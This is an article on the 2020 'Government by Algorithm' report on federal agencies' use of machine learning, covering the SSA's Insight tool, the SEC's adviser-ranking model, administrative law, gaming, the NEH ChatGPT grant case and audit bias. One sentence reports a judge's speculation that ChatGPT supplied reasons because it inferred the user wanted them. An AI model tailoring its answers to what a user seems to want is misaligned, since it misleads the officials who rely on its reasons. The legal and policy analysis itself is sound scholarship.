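# "Government by Algorithm": the 2020 report to the Administrative Conference on law, accountability and expertise in federal agencies' use of AI

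## The report, the tools it studied and the law it applies

*Government by Algorithm* (2020) is a report on how US federal agencies use machine learning, and on the legal and institutional problems that come with it. Machine learning here means software that learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. The Office of the Chair of the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) commissioned the report. ACUS is a federal agency that studies how other agencies make decisions and recommends improvements. Four legal scholars led the work: David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho of Stanford, Catherine Sharkey of New York University, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then a justice of the Supreme Court of California.

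According to a disclaimer at the front, the report's views are those of its authors and do not necessarily reflect those of the Conference or its members, which makes it scholarship rather than federal guidance. The authors declined to take a general position on whether government should use these tools. They wanted to find out how agencies were using them and what legal questions that use raised.

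### What the survey counted

Earlier research had covered only a handful of agencies, as Christopher Walker noted in *AI Agents in Federal Agencies*, a 2020 review of the report for the legal journal Jotwell. The team started from an ACUS list of roughly 300 agencies, bureaus and offices. They kept those with at least 400 employees and removed 21 military and intelligence bodies, about which reliable public information is hard to get, leaving 142. Between January and August 2019 the researchers searched public sources on each, including agency websites, press releases, congressional testimony and academic studies. They had also tried sending officials a questionnaire, but found agency-by-agency web searches more reliable.

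"Government by Algorithm" counted as a "use case" any instance in which an agency had used machine learning, or considered using it, to carry out a core function. It excluded conventional statistics, older software built on rules that experts write by hand, and work such as a Federal Reserve economist's research paper with little connection to the Fed's regulatory duties.

On this definition, 64 of the 142 agencies (45%) had at least one use case, and together they had 157. Agencies had fully deployed only 53 of these, about a third. The rest were plans, pilots and partial deployments, so the 45% figure is a better measure of interest in machine learning than of its use. The ten heaviest users, led by the Office of Justice Programs with 12 use cases and the Securities and Exchange Commission with 10, accounted for 77 of the 157. Walker observed that most of the experimenting agencies had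 substantial resources, while many poorer ones, such as those handling immigration and veterans' affairs, seemed to be doing little.

Computer scientists on the team then rated how technically advanced each use case was. They counted logistic regression, a standard statistical method, as lower sophistication and deep learning, which uses large neural networks, as higher. They could clearly place only 12% of use cases in the higher group. They could not rate 61%, because the public documentation was too thin or the tool was still under development, so the true share in the higher group may be above 12% (it was 31% among the use cases they could rate). The 61% is more troubling for anyone trying to judge an agency's tool from outside, because even trained computer scientists often could not tell from public documents what method an agency was using.

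Agency staff developed 53% of the use cases in-house. Commercial contractors accounted for 33%, and the other 14% came from non-commercial collaborations such as university partnerships and prize competitions. The in-house share was higher than much of the literature had assumed, and it supports the report's later argument that an agency's own technologists tend to build tools better suited to its work and its law. These 2019 percentages, too, include plans and pilots, so the split may be different for tools in daily operation.

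All of these figures are now out of date. The latest consolidated federal inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 use cases, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the 2023 total at 710. Some of that growth reflects fuller reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 in a single year mainly because it began to list research projects, its spokeswoman told FedScoop for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

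### Insight: checking disability decisions

Two tools come up repeatedly in the report's legal analysis. The first belongs to the Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays disability benefits to people who cannot work because of a medical condition expected to last at least a year or end in death. A state office makes the initial decision and reconsiders it on request. A claimant who loses can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge, an agency official who decides cases, and can then appeal to the SSA's Appeals Council. In 2016 the agency received more than 2.5 million claims, and almost 700,000 reached the hearing level. Some judges granted benefits in over 90% of cases and others in under 10%, which raised doubts about accuracy and fairness.

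Kurt Glaze, an SSA attorney turned programmer, developed a set of tools called Insight to improve the quality of written decisions. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. Staff run Insight on a draft with a click. It first extracts the findings and reasoning from the text, which is made easier because SSA decisions follow standard templates and address the same five questions in the same order. It then retrieves information from the agency's existing records on the case, such as the claimant's date of birth. Finally, it compares the two and runs its checks.

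There are more than 30 of these checks, and each can raise a "quality flag". Some are simple, such as checking whether the draft cites a regulation that does not exist or applies a rule meant for people of a different age. Others are harder, such as checking whether what the draft says the claimant can still physically do matches the demands of a job in the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, a reference catalogue of occupations. Many flags combine fixed rules with machine learning. For instance, a rule might search for particular phrases about the claimant's capacity, with a model trained on a fairly small set of labeled examples as a fallback.

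Staff decide how to respond to Insight's flags. The software does not decide any part of a claim or recommend a remedy, and its interface displays a reminder to treat alerts as a starting point. The Social Security Administration (2024) lists Insight in its AI inventory as "decision support software".

The flags can be wrong, since the developers included any flag whose accuracy was above 80%. One misread word in a scanned record can set off several false flags at once. The job catalogue dates from the late 1990s, so a flag that matches it can still be wrong about today's jobs. In the SSA's internal studies, Insight is associated with better and faster work, though Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluation has been limited.

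Appeals staff have had Insight since late 2017 to review decisions that judges have already issued, and hearing offices have had it since late 2018. At the time of the report, the SSA required hearing offices to use it for fully favorable decisions but left it optional for unfavorable ones, so a claimant who lost could not be sure that anyone had run the check.

### The Form ADV predictor: ranking investment advisers

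The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces securities laws but cannot investigate every firm closely. Investment advisers who manage more than $25 million must send it a Form ADV each year, which covers their business, clients, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history, much of it in free text. The SEC's predictor analyzes these filings to help staff decide which advisers to look at first.

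The process has several steps, which Engstrom and colleagues set out:

1. Software converts the filings from PDF into usable blocks of text.
2. A technique called latent Dirichlet allocation finds topics in the text, which are roughly groups of words that tend to occur together. Nobody specifies the topics in advance.
3. The topics go into a second model, along with information that SEC staff gathered from interviews and site visits. This model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It has learned from past advisers whom staff referred to the SEC's enforcement arm.
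4. The model marks each current adviser as high, medium or low priority. High-priority filings go to SEC staff with an explanation that includes a rough measure of how much each feature mattered. Staff decide whether to take the case further.

Because fraud is hard to observe directly, the model in the third step learns from referrals, which are decisions by SEC staff. It therefore ranks advisers high when they resemble people the SEC pursued in the past, and advisers committing a new kind of fraud, or a kind that staff have tended to miss, may not rank high. Engstrom and colleagues see this danger in enforcement tools generally. They cite predictive policing, where a model retrained on its own arrest data can keep sending officers to the same neighborhoods regardless of the actual crime rate. The SEC also has a reason to keep the model's details private, since an adviser who knew them could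 word a filing to avoid attention.

### Why the outputs can be hard to explain

Earlier government software was easier to account for than machine learning. An expert system follows if-then rules, so an official can find the rule that produced a given result. A traditional statistical model uses relatively few variables, while a machine-learning model may use hundreds or thousands. Engstrom and colleagues distinguish two problems that result.

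Even a model's engineers may not know how it reached a particular output or which variable drove it. When they do know, the pattern may still make no sense to a human being. "Government by Algorithm" cites the legal scholar Paul Ohm's example of a model that uses the kind of fruit people eat for breakfast to predict whether they will buy shoes. An agency could disclose a rule like that in full, and a person who lost a benefit because of it would still have no reason they could understand or argue with.

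How serious this is depends on the tool. If Insight flags a citation to a nonexistent regulation, the reason is clear, and anyone can check it by looking up the regulation. A high ranking from the Form ADV predictor is harder to explain, because it combines many decision trees and features. An investigator might learn from the measure of importance that a topic about fees carried a lot of weight, but not why that topic should suggest misconduct.

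Researchers have been working on "explainable AI", methods that rank a model's inputs by importance or show how it reached its output. Engstrom and colleagues thought these might ease the problem over time, but stressed how little anyone understood the most advanced neural networks. Six years later, Brookings still described AI systems as "somewhat inscrutable" and listed this as one of the difficulties for federal agencies. An administrator can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, but may be unable to do the same when an AI system recommends denying someone a benefit.

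### The legal basics

Explanation matters here because administrative law, the constitutional and statutory law that governs agencies, generally requires officials to give reasons when they act on people's rights. The central statute is the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946, which covers two main kinds of agency action. In rulemaking, an agency sets general standards, as the SSA does when it issues regulations on how to assess a disability. In adjudication, it decides a particular case, such as one person's claim for benefits. Some adjudications require a hearing with evidence, as SSA appeals do, but a vast number of other agency decisions do not.

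Before adopting a rule, an agency must usually publish a proposal, invite public comment and respond to the significant comments, a procedure called notice and comment. Congress did not write the procedure with software in mind, and it is unsettled whether an algorithmic tool can require it. Engstrom and colleagues think some tools may qualify as rules because their code puts legal principles and agency priorities into practice. An agency that skipped notice and comment for such a tool would risk having a court strike the tool down.

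Courts can also review an agency's actions under the APA's arbitrary-and-capricious test. They can set a decision aside if the agency failed to consider the relevant factors or explain its decision reasonably, but not merely because another choice would have been better. Judges have applied this test with varying rigor, from a light touch to "hard look" review. The difference could be large for an agency defending an algorithmic tool. A judge applying a light touch might accept a general account of how the model works and how staff use it, while a judge taking a hard look might want to know why the agency chose its training data and what it did about known errors.

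The due process clause of the Constitution's Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away a person's liberty or property without fair procedure, and the Fourteenth Amendment applies the same principle to the states. Property here includes many government benefits. Fair procedure usually requires at least notice of what the government intends to do and a chance to respond.

Much of the academic debate about government algorithms had focused on due process. Engstrom and colleagues argue that statutes deserve more attention, because courts avoid ruling on constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds. If this is right, a challenge to a tool like Insight or the Form ADV predictor will more often depend on the APA and the agency's own statute than on the Constitution, so an agency's lawyers should start with those statutes.

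## Giving reasons without helping people game the tool

The APA requires an agency to state its findings, its conclusions and the reasons for them when it makes a decision after a formal hearing. An agency that relies on machine learning may be unable to give full reasons because some models are opaque. If it explains the model in detail, the people it regulates may learn how to get a better result without changing their conduct.

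### Two ways to explain a model

Engstrom and colleagues describe two approaches to the first problem. One is to accept that the explanation of any single decision will be incomplete and to add an explanation of the whole system, covering the data the model learned from, the choices its designers made and the factors that generally drive its predictions. The agency can then keep its most accurate model, but the added explanation is about cases in general.

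The other approach is to simplify the model by limiting the number of inputs or ruling out methods such as deep learning. Suppose the SEC replaced its Form ADV predictor with a short checklist covering an adviser's disciplinary history and conflicts of interest. Anyone could trace a ranking back to the answers, but the checklist might miss warning signs in the free text. Engstrom and colleagues warn that a cruder SEC tool could expose firms to undue prosecutions and waste scarce staff time. The loss of accuracy will vary, and an agency can estimate it by running both models on past cases. If the simple model makes only slightly more errors, the agency will find it hard to justify using one that nobody can follow.

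In *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019), the legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue that existing law can accept system-level reasons, so an agency can satisfy its duty by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. Their view has considerable merit, because judges often defer to agencies on technical questions and do not expect a full account of a human official's reasoning. Engstrom and Ho, who helped write the report, object in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020) that Coglianese and Lehr based their analysis almost entirely on potential uses of algorithms and said little about tools that agencies actually had.

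In an invented example, a woman loses a disability claim after a model gives it a low score, and she asks why. The agency tells her that the model predicts eligibility, was trained on several hundred thousand past decisions and is right 94% of the time. This would help a judge decide whether the agency was reasonable to adopt the model. But it would not tell the woman whether the model had misread her back injury or missed a hospital record, so she would not know what to correct on appeal.

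A claimant who loses is in a much better position if an official has examined her file and written findings about her condition. Those findings are the reasons for her loss, and the agency needs to explain how the system works only to justify the model's part in the process. Insight works roughly this way, since a judge decides the claim and the software checks the draft. If the model's score had decided her claim, the agency would have no reason specific to her. Coglianese and Lehr's argument is therefore much stronger for tools that assist a decision than for tools that make one.

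An agency could also give a fuller account of the individual result. Engstrom and Ho say this would include the smallest change in the facts that would have changed the outcome, and would explain why similar cases came out differently. The claimant might learn that she would have won if her records had shown she could stand for no more than two hours. She could then dispute that fact, or argue that the SSA's regulations do not make it decisive.

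Handing over the code alone may achieve less than this. Arkansas replaced nurses' decisions about how many hours of care disabled Medicaid recipients should get with an algorithm. The recipients' lawyer, Kevin De Liban, obtained it as a 21-page printout that was extremely hard to scrutinize. In 2018 a state court stopped the agency from using the algorithm, but only because the agency had failed to notify people of the change. Engstrom and Ho take this as a sign that courts and litigants lack the capacity to examine such tools on their merits.

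### When courts will review an enforcement tool

A person who has lost a benefit can usually get to court eventually, but a tool that an agency uses to choose whom to investigate is much harder to challenge. The main obstacle is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death-row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of certain drugs in lethal injections. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review a decision not to enforce. Such decisions involve balancing many factors, including how best to use limited staff, which the Court thought agencies were far better equipped to do than judges.

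Engstrom and Ho find the exceptions narrow. A court can step in if Congress has made enforcement mandatory and set a standard for it, or if the agency has in effect abandoned its statutory duty. Using a tool merely to shorten the list of targets would not normally amount to abandonment. So an investor who lost money to an adviser that the SEC's predictor had marked as low priority would probably be unable to challenge the ranking.

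An adviser that the predictor wrongly marked as high priority would not do much better. Under *FTC v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1980), a decision to start an enforcement action is not final, so the adviser must wait until the agency's case is over to challenge it in court. If the adviser is cleared, the law does not treat the cost of its defense as an injury. If it is found liable, a court may treat any fault in the tool as harmless, since the adviser did break the law.

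Algorithmic tools could weaken the case for this immunity. In *Chaney* the Court contrasted agency action, which gives judges a "focus" for review, with inaction, which often does not. An investigator may never write down the reasons for passing over a firm. A model has an explicit objective and applies the same procedure to every firm, so its code may give a judge something to examine. Engstrom and Ho point out that courts could then review the intelligible tools but not the most opaque ones. An agency that wanted to avoid judicial review would have a reason to choose an opaque model. This is a realistic worry, because Engstrom and Ho learned in interviews that some officials had deliberately piloted tools where judicial scrutiny was unlikely.

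The argument also depends on how one reads *Chaney*. If the case rests on the idea that agencies know best how to spend their resources, then writing their priorities in code does not weaken the presumption against judicial review. Engstrom and colleagues therefore suggest that Congress or the courts may wish to relax that presumption. Courts would then review more tools, but the litigation would cause delay and take up staff time.

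### When a tool is a rule

The public may also be able to comment on a tool before an agency uses it on anyone. The APA requires notice and comment for legislative rules, but not for policy statements, interpretations or internal procedures. To draw these distinctions, which one court described as "enshrouded in considerable smog", courts consider whether a rule binds the agency's staff, whether it substantially changes people's rights and how much it adds to existing law.

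Engstrom and Ho give two examples that are hard to reconcile. In *McLouth Steel v. Thomas* (1988), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used a model to predict levels of hazardous waste. The agency argued that the model was only one of many tools and did not determine the result. A federal appeals court agreed that staff kept some discretion, but still held that the model was a legislative rule. In 2007 the same court considered agreements in which the EPA promised not to take enforcement action against livestock farms until it had worked out how to measure their emissions. The agreements left the agency's enforcers almost no discretion, yet the court held that the agreements were not legislative rules. So an agency's lawyer cannot safely assume that a tool is exempt from notice and comment because a person makes the final decision.

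Even when an agency uses notice and comment, the public may learn little. The SSA has a model that picks out disability claims likely to succeed, so that staff can grant them quickly. It put this process through notice and comment in 2006 because it had to amend its procedural rules. The SSA said in the notice that the model would consider factors such as medical history and treatment, and would select claims with a "high degree of probability" of disability. It gave no further detail, so commenters could not have known how high the probability had to be.

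Retraining also complicates notice and comment. The SEC's predictor is trained on a growing set of past referrals, so by the time the agency has answered the comments on one version, it may be running a substantially different one. Similarly, in litigation, an update may remove a faulty prediction before a judge examines it. Repeating notice and comment for every update would make frequent retraining impractical. An agency might instead seek comment on what should stay fixed, such as the model's purpose, the kinds of data it may use and the error rates that would force a new review. It could then retrain within those limits and keep a copy of each version, so that a court could examine the one that affected a particular person.

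### Two possible triggers for public comment

Engstrom and colleagues propose two tests an amended APA could use to decide when a tool needs notice and comment. The simpler test is whether staff must use the tool. They call this a crude proxy for how much human discretion the tool displaces. It would have covered Insight only for fully favorable decisions, where its use was mandatory, and would have exempted the SEC's tools, which enforcement staff were free to ignore. But an optional tool can still decide most cases if busy staff nearly always follow it. Engstrom and Ho therefore say that human review should weigh against requiring notice and comment only if reviewers have the time and independence to disagree.

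The other trigger is the tool's risk threshold. Many enforcement models give each firm a score between 0 and 1, and the agency chooses the score above which a firm counts as high risk. At a threshold of 0 the tool makes no difference, because staff have to look at every firm. Raising the threshold leaves more firms with little scrutiny, assuming staff pay little attention to those the tool has not flagged.

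The threshold also determines which mistakes the agency will make. If an agency oversees 10,000 firms and 200 of them are breaking the law, a low threshold might flag 1,000 firms, including 160 violators, while a high threshold might flag 250, including 100 violators. Each investigation of an innocent firm might cost the firm and the agency a combined $10,000.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
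|---|---:|---:|
| Firms flagged | 1,000 | 250 |
| Violators caught | 160 | 100 |
| Innocent firms investigated | 840 | 150 |
| Violators missed | 40 | 100 |
| Cost of wrong investigations | $8.4 million | $1.5 million |
| Total cost if each missed violation costs $100,000 | $12.4 million | $11.5 million |
| Total cost if each missed violation costs $150,000 | $14.4 million | $16.5 million |

The high threshold costs $0.9 million less than the low one if each missed violation does $100,000 of harm, but $2.1 million more if each does $150,000. The two cost the same at $115,000. The model is the same in each case, and even with a more accurate one, the agency would still have to decide how to weigh a defrauded client's savings against the trouble of an unnecessary investigation.

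Where to set the cutoff for flagging firms is a policy choice, so Engstrom and Ho think public comment may be most useful here. The agency would do better to ask what balance of errors is acceptable than to ask about a particular score, because a cutoff of 0.7 may flag a different number of firms after the model is retrained. This question would also reveal little about what leads the model to flag a firm.

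"Government by Algorithm" also considers notice and comment more appropriate when a tool helps some groups more than others, as the SSA's quick grants might if people who apply on paper miss out. The report favors it more for tools used in benefits than in enforcement. It does not recommend the procedure for every tool, because notice and comment is slow and could discourage agencies from improving their technology.

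### How people game a tool, and what it costs to stop them

If a firm stops cheating its clients because it wants a lower risk score, it is doing what the SEC wants. A firm games the tool when it changes only the model's input. Suppose filings with a lot of text about unusual fees tend to score high on the Form ADV predictor. Without treating its clients any differently, an adviser who knew this could describe its fees in blander words, or add pages of routine material so that the topic made up a smaller share of the document.

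Software can help find such changes. Researchers have shown that adding noise too faint for people to notice can make an image-recognition model mistake a panda for a gibbon. Similarly, adding a few words that mean nothing to a human reader can change how a model classifies a document. Engstrom and Ho warn that the SEC might never discover that an adviser had evaded detection in this way.

Large firms are likely to gain most from gaming these tools, because they can afford computer scientists and quantitative analysts to work out how a model behaves. Enforcement may then fall more heavily on small firms, even if they are no more likely to break the law. Contractors could make this worse by selling advice to the companies their government tools assess. Engstrom and colleagues fear that people will stop supporting such tools if they think they are rigged.

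The report lists several defenses against gaming, most of which make it harder for an agency to give reasons for its decisions. A more complex model is harder to reverse-engineer but also harder to explain. Changing the tool periodically soon makes what gamers know out of date, but it does the same to what the public has been told. An agency can add randomness so that nobody can be sure of avoiding scrutiny, but then it may treat two firms with identical filings differently, and the only honest explanation it can give is chance. Designers can also train a model against simulated attackers, which makes it harder to game but less interpretable.

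An agency can also rely on traits that people cannot readily change. This may reduce gaming, but someone with a bad score can then do nothing to improve it, and using traits such as age or ethnicity raises problems of discrimination. Finally, an agency can punish dishonest filings, as the Patent and Trademark Office can when applicants breach their duty of candor. This is the one defense that does not require a more obscure model, but the agency has to catch the offenders, which can be expensive. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that an agency should sometimes tolerate gaming for the sake of transparency, or not build a tool at all.

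"Government by Algorithm" favors disclosing more about tools for benefits than about tools for enforcement. It suggests that publishing the full code might make sense for disability or veterans' benefits, where mistakes are very serious for claimants and the risk of gaming is lower. A claimant who knows the criteria can supply the right evidence but cannot easily invent years of medical records, whereas an investment adviser who knows the SEC's criteria may use them to avoid detection. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records, already reflects this difference by exempting many law-enforcement files.

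The distinction is sensible, but it has limits for both kinds of tool. A benefits tool's code may look faultless when the error is in its training data, which privacy law can prevent the SSA from releasing. A contractor may also claim the code as a trade secret. In enforcement, *Chaney* and *Standard Oil* already limit judicial review, so the tools the public knows least about are also the ones judges are least likely to examine. An agency could reduce this problem by publishing its error rates and its policy on thresholds while keeping the model's inputs confidential.

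### A court examines a chatbot's reasons

"Government by Algorithm" raised concerns about models that give no reasons. Chatbots have since created a different problem, because they can produce a plausible reason for almost anything. The problem came before a federal court in New York after the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, in April 2025. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) described how the government had chosen which grants to end.

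Two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created in 2025 to cut spending, did much of the work. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it. Neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced city building codes. Fox combined its answers with ratings by the NEH's own staff to make the final lists.

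The acting chairman of the NEH, whose name appeared on the termination letters, did not know that Fox had used ChatGPT. When lawyers later showed him some of ChatGPT's explanations, he agreed that they did not make sense. One version of the letter said the grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities. It did not mention DEI or ChatGPT, so a scholar could not have learned from it why their project had lost its money.

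The court made its first important ruling about reasons on December 18, 2025. The government had given the court 27 documents as its record of the decision. McMahon found that they contained nothing written at the time to explain how officials had selected grants, who had applied the criteria or what information they had looked at. Under the APA, a court must review everything the decision-makers considered, directly or indirectly, and an agency cannot fill a gap with reasons it thinks of later. McMahon ordered the government to complete the record. It produced about 3,700 more documents, which for the first time included material on the use of ChatGPT.

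In her final judgment on May 7, 2026, McMahon held that the terminations violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She did not decide the case under the arbitrary-and-capricious test, so the judgment does not establish that an agency breaks the APA whenever it adopts a chatbot's reasons.

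The explanations were still important evidence. McMahon found that in hundreds of cases they showed ChatGPT had labeled a grant as DEI solely because it concerned a particular race, gender or other protected trait. One such grant was for a documentary about the 1873 Colfax massacre of Black Americans. Fox testified that he agreed with the label because the film focused on a single race. The government therefore could not plausibly deny that it had used race to choose which grants to end. McMahon also suggested that ChatGPT might have supplied reasons because it inferred that the user wanted them, but this was speculation, not a finding.

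The December ruling has the more general lesson for agencies that use chatbots, which is that prompts, outputs and spreadsheets can all form part of the record a court examines, even when people outside the agency produced them. Officials should therefore define their criteria before they start, check each answer against the file and record who checked it. Fear of gaming could not have justified secrecy here, because the grantees had submitted their applications long before and could not reword them. The government appealed the May judgment on July 6, 2026, according to *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the case.

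## Fair hearings and equal treatment

An agency that can explain its tool may still have to let people contest the result. The process for doing so varies widely. A disability claimant who appeals within the SSA gets something close to a trial before an administrative law judge, and in 2017 the SSA employed 86% of the government's 1,931 administrative law judges. But according to Engstrom and colleagues, as many as 90% of federal agency decisions are made without a hearing at which both sides can present and rebut evidence.

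### How much procedure the Constitution requires

Courts usually decide how much procedure due process requires by applying a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about the SSA. The agency had stopped George Eldridge's disability payments without first holding a hearing. The Supreme Court weighed his interest in the payments, the risk of error and the likely value of more procedure, and the government's interest, including the cost. It decided a hearing afterwards was enough, partly because Eldridge would receive back pay if he won.

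Engstrom and Ho apply this test to the model that the SSA uses to grant strong claims quickly. The strongest complaint would come from a claimant whom the model overlooked and who won benefits months later through the ordinary process. Because that claimant receives back pay, a court may treat the loss as small, even if the claimant had to borrow money in the meantime. Letting every applicant question the model with expert witnesses would be expensive. Engstrom and Ho conclude that the test offers "limited hope".

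The legal scholar Danielle Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, argues that the *Mathews* balancing test is poorly suited to automated systems. Working out how a system reaches its decisions has a high fixed cost, while the benefit is spread across all the decisions that the work corrects. A court looking at one person's case will therefore weigh the full cost against a very small part of the benefit.

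Suppose a thorough audit of a tool costs $2 million, far more than any one disability claim is worth. If the tool affected all of the almost 700,000 disability appeals of 2016, the audit would cost under $3 per appeal. If the audit showed that the tool had caused 1% of those people to be wrongly denied benefits, it would cost less than $300 per wrong decision.

*Mathews* leaves some room for this argument, because the Court said that procedures should reflect the risk of error across cases generally. The greater difficulty may be getting the evidence before a judge. A claimant with a few thousand dollars at stake has no reason to pay for a $2 million audit and is better off arguing about a missing hospital record. Courts may therefore correct individual mistakes for years without finding the fault in the tool that caused them.

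### Trusting the tool too much or too little

Agencies often respond to such worries by having a person make the final decision. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when it is wrong, weakens this safeguard. Citron described state benefits systems in Colorado, California and Texas that made large numbers of wrong decisions even though eligibility workers reviewed and finalized them. Programmers had mistranslated the law into code, and the reviewers often missed the resulting errors.

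Time pressure probably makes automation bias worse. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that patent examiners with strict quotas may not look beyond the search results that a tool ranks highest. SSA staff might check a draft only until it clears Insight's flags, and gradually stop noticing the kinds of error that Insight doesn't flag.

Some officials ignore tools that are more accurate than they are. Research suggests that experts, such as administrative law judges, are particularly likely to do this. If some judges follow a tool and others disregard it, the tool will do little to narrow the wide gaps between their grant rates.

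An agency cannot tell whether staff are checking a tool's output just by measuring how often they agree with it. An agreement rate of 97% could mean that the tool is nearly always right or that nobody is checking. Having staff decide a random set of cases without the tool would help the agency find out which is true.

In 2019 the agency's internal watchdog examined how staff were getting on with Insight, in the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (2019). Engstrom and colleagues report the results of its survey of users:

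- 20% said the flags were not accurate, while 80% said they were.
- 35% said they had no way to submit feedback where Insight needed improvement.
- 30% said Insight had improved the time it took to process cases.

The 20% is a share of respondents, so it does not mean that one flag in five was wrong. The 30% seems to conflict with the SSA's internal reports that Insight saved time, though users may not notice a small saving. The feedback figure is the most worrying because adjudicators who read the case files are the people most likely to spot a faulty flag, and about a third of those surveyed knew of no way to report one. The inspector general recommended that the SSA develop measures of whether Insight was achieving its goals.

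### Common questions and human judges

An agency does not have to reopen every question at every hearing. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), a former hotel maid challenged the SSA's use of a published grid to decide whether there were jobs she could do. The grid gave an answer for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience. The Supreme Court upheld the grid. The Social Security Act requires individual decisions based on evidence from a hearing, but the agency could use rulemaking to settle a question common to many claimants, and claimants could still argue that the grid did not fit their circumstances.

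An agency might cite *Campbell* to defend a tool that answers a question common to many cases, but the SSA had adopted its grid as a rule that anyone could read. A machine-learning model may be too opaque to read that way, and retraining can change it. The comparison is strongest if the agency has put the model through notice and comment and lets claimants show why its answer is wrong for them.

"Government by Algorithm" also asks whether due process includes a right to a human decision-maker, and leaves the question open. If hearings exist only to produce accurate decisions, a machine that is accurate enough could replace the judge. But hearings also let people tell their story to someone who must listen, and research has found that people see a process as more legitimate when they have a voice in it. Human judges can also recognize a case that the rule-makers did not foresee.

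The APA may already prevent agencies from replacing the human who presides over a formal hearing with AI, because it requires a presiding employee. The many decisions made without such a hearing have no comparable protection. "Government by Algorithm" predicts that AI tools will take over gradually, for instance by assembling the facts and law around a case before a judge sees it. Such a tool could affect the outcome by omitting relevant facts or law, even when a human judge presides.

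Engstrom and colleagues also see a possible benefit: software that does the repetitive work could give judges more time to listen to claimants and explain the law. The SSA reported that suggesting an order for staff to handle similar appeals cut processing time by 12%, but staff chose whether to take part, so the figure may partly reflect who volunteered. People may eventually sue agencies for *not* using a tool, arguing that it would have made better or faster decisions.

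### Why leaving out race is not enough

A fair hearing does little for someone who does not know that a tool works worse for people like them. The simplest precaution is to remove race and sex from the data so that the tool cannot use them directly. Engstrom and colleagues warn that "formal blindness can be functional discrimination," because a model with many other variables can often infer race and sex with great accuracy. For example, a hiring model might mark down graduates of women's colleges without any record of an applicant's sex.

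Unequal results can also come from what an agency designs a model to detect. The clearest federal evidence is in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study that Ho, one of the leaders of the 2020 report, helped supervise. It covers about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the 780,000 Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits of those returns.

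The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated each person's probability of being Black from their first name, surname and neighborhood. They then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate it and the other likely to overstate it, and tested their assumptions on North Carolina records in which people had stated their race. They estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points. The audit rate for the whole population was 0.54%.

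Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supplements the income of low-paid workers. Automated systems chose most of these audits without using race as an input. Even among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the researchers found that the IRS audited Black claimants more often.

Elzayn and colleagues then used audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing which EITC returns to audit. They kept the total number of audits the same and changed what the model predicted.

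| How the agency selects EITC returns | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Simulation: largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Simulation: largest predicted total of unpaid tax | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Searching for overclaimed credits almost reproduced the actual gap between Black and other claimants, while searching for all unpaid tax reversed it. The people who underpaid most were often hiding business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. Black claimants' returns more often appeared to break the rules on claiming children, an error that a search for overclaimed credits finds.

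The IRS keeps its actual model confidential, so these simulations cannot identify every cause of the gap. They do show that the gap depends heavily on whether the IRS chooses to pursue all unpaid tax. Doing so would recover more money, but audits of business income cost more. The IRS conducts most audits by mail, which is relatively cheap for the agency, but a low-income family may have to wait for its refund until the audit ends.

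Congressional leaders called for a closer look at race in IRS enforcement (Kamath, Ng and Shanthikumar 2024). In May 2023, after an early version of the study appeared, IRS Commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate Finance Committee's chair that the agency's initial findings supported the conclusion that it may audit Black taxpayers at higher rates. That September, Werfel said the IRS would substantially reduce mail audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and certain other credits. In 2020, Engstrom and colleagues had found no agency with a systematic procedure for checking its tools for bias. The tax study provides a method for such checks that agencies can use even when they have no data on race.

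### Fairness measures that conflict

Once an agency has data on different groups, it must decide what equal treatment means. It might want the tool to flag the same share of innocent people in each group (equal false positive rates) and to miss the same share of violators (equal false negative rates). It might also want a flag to be equally reliable for each group, so that the same share of flagged people are violators (predictive parity).

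A tool can have the same error rates for two groups even though its flags are much less reliable for one of them. For example, there might be two groups of 1,000 taxpayers, with 500 violators in group A and 200 in group B. The tool catches 80% of the violators in each group and wrongly flags 20% of the innocent people. In group A it flags 400 violators and 100 innocent people, so 80% of its flags are correct. In group B it flags 160 violators and 160 innocent people, so only 50% are correct.

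The agency could make the flags equally reliable by wrongly flagging only 40 innocent people in group B. But then it would flag 5% of the innocent people in group B and 20% of those in group A. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova expressed the relationship in a 2017 formula:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

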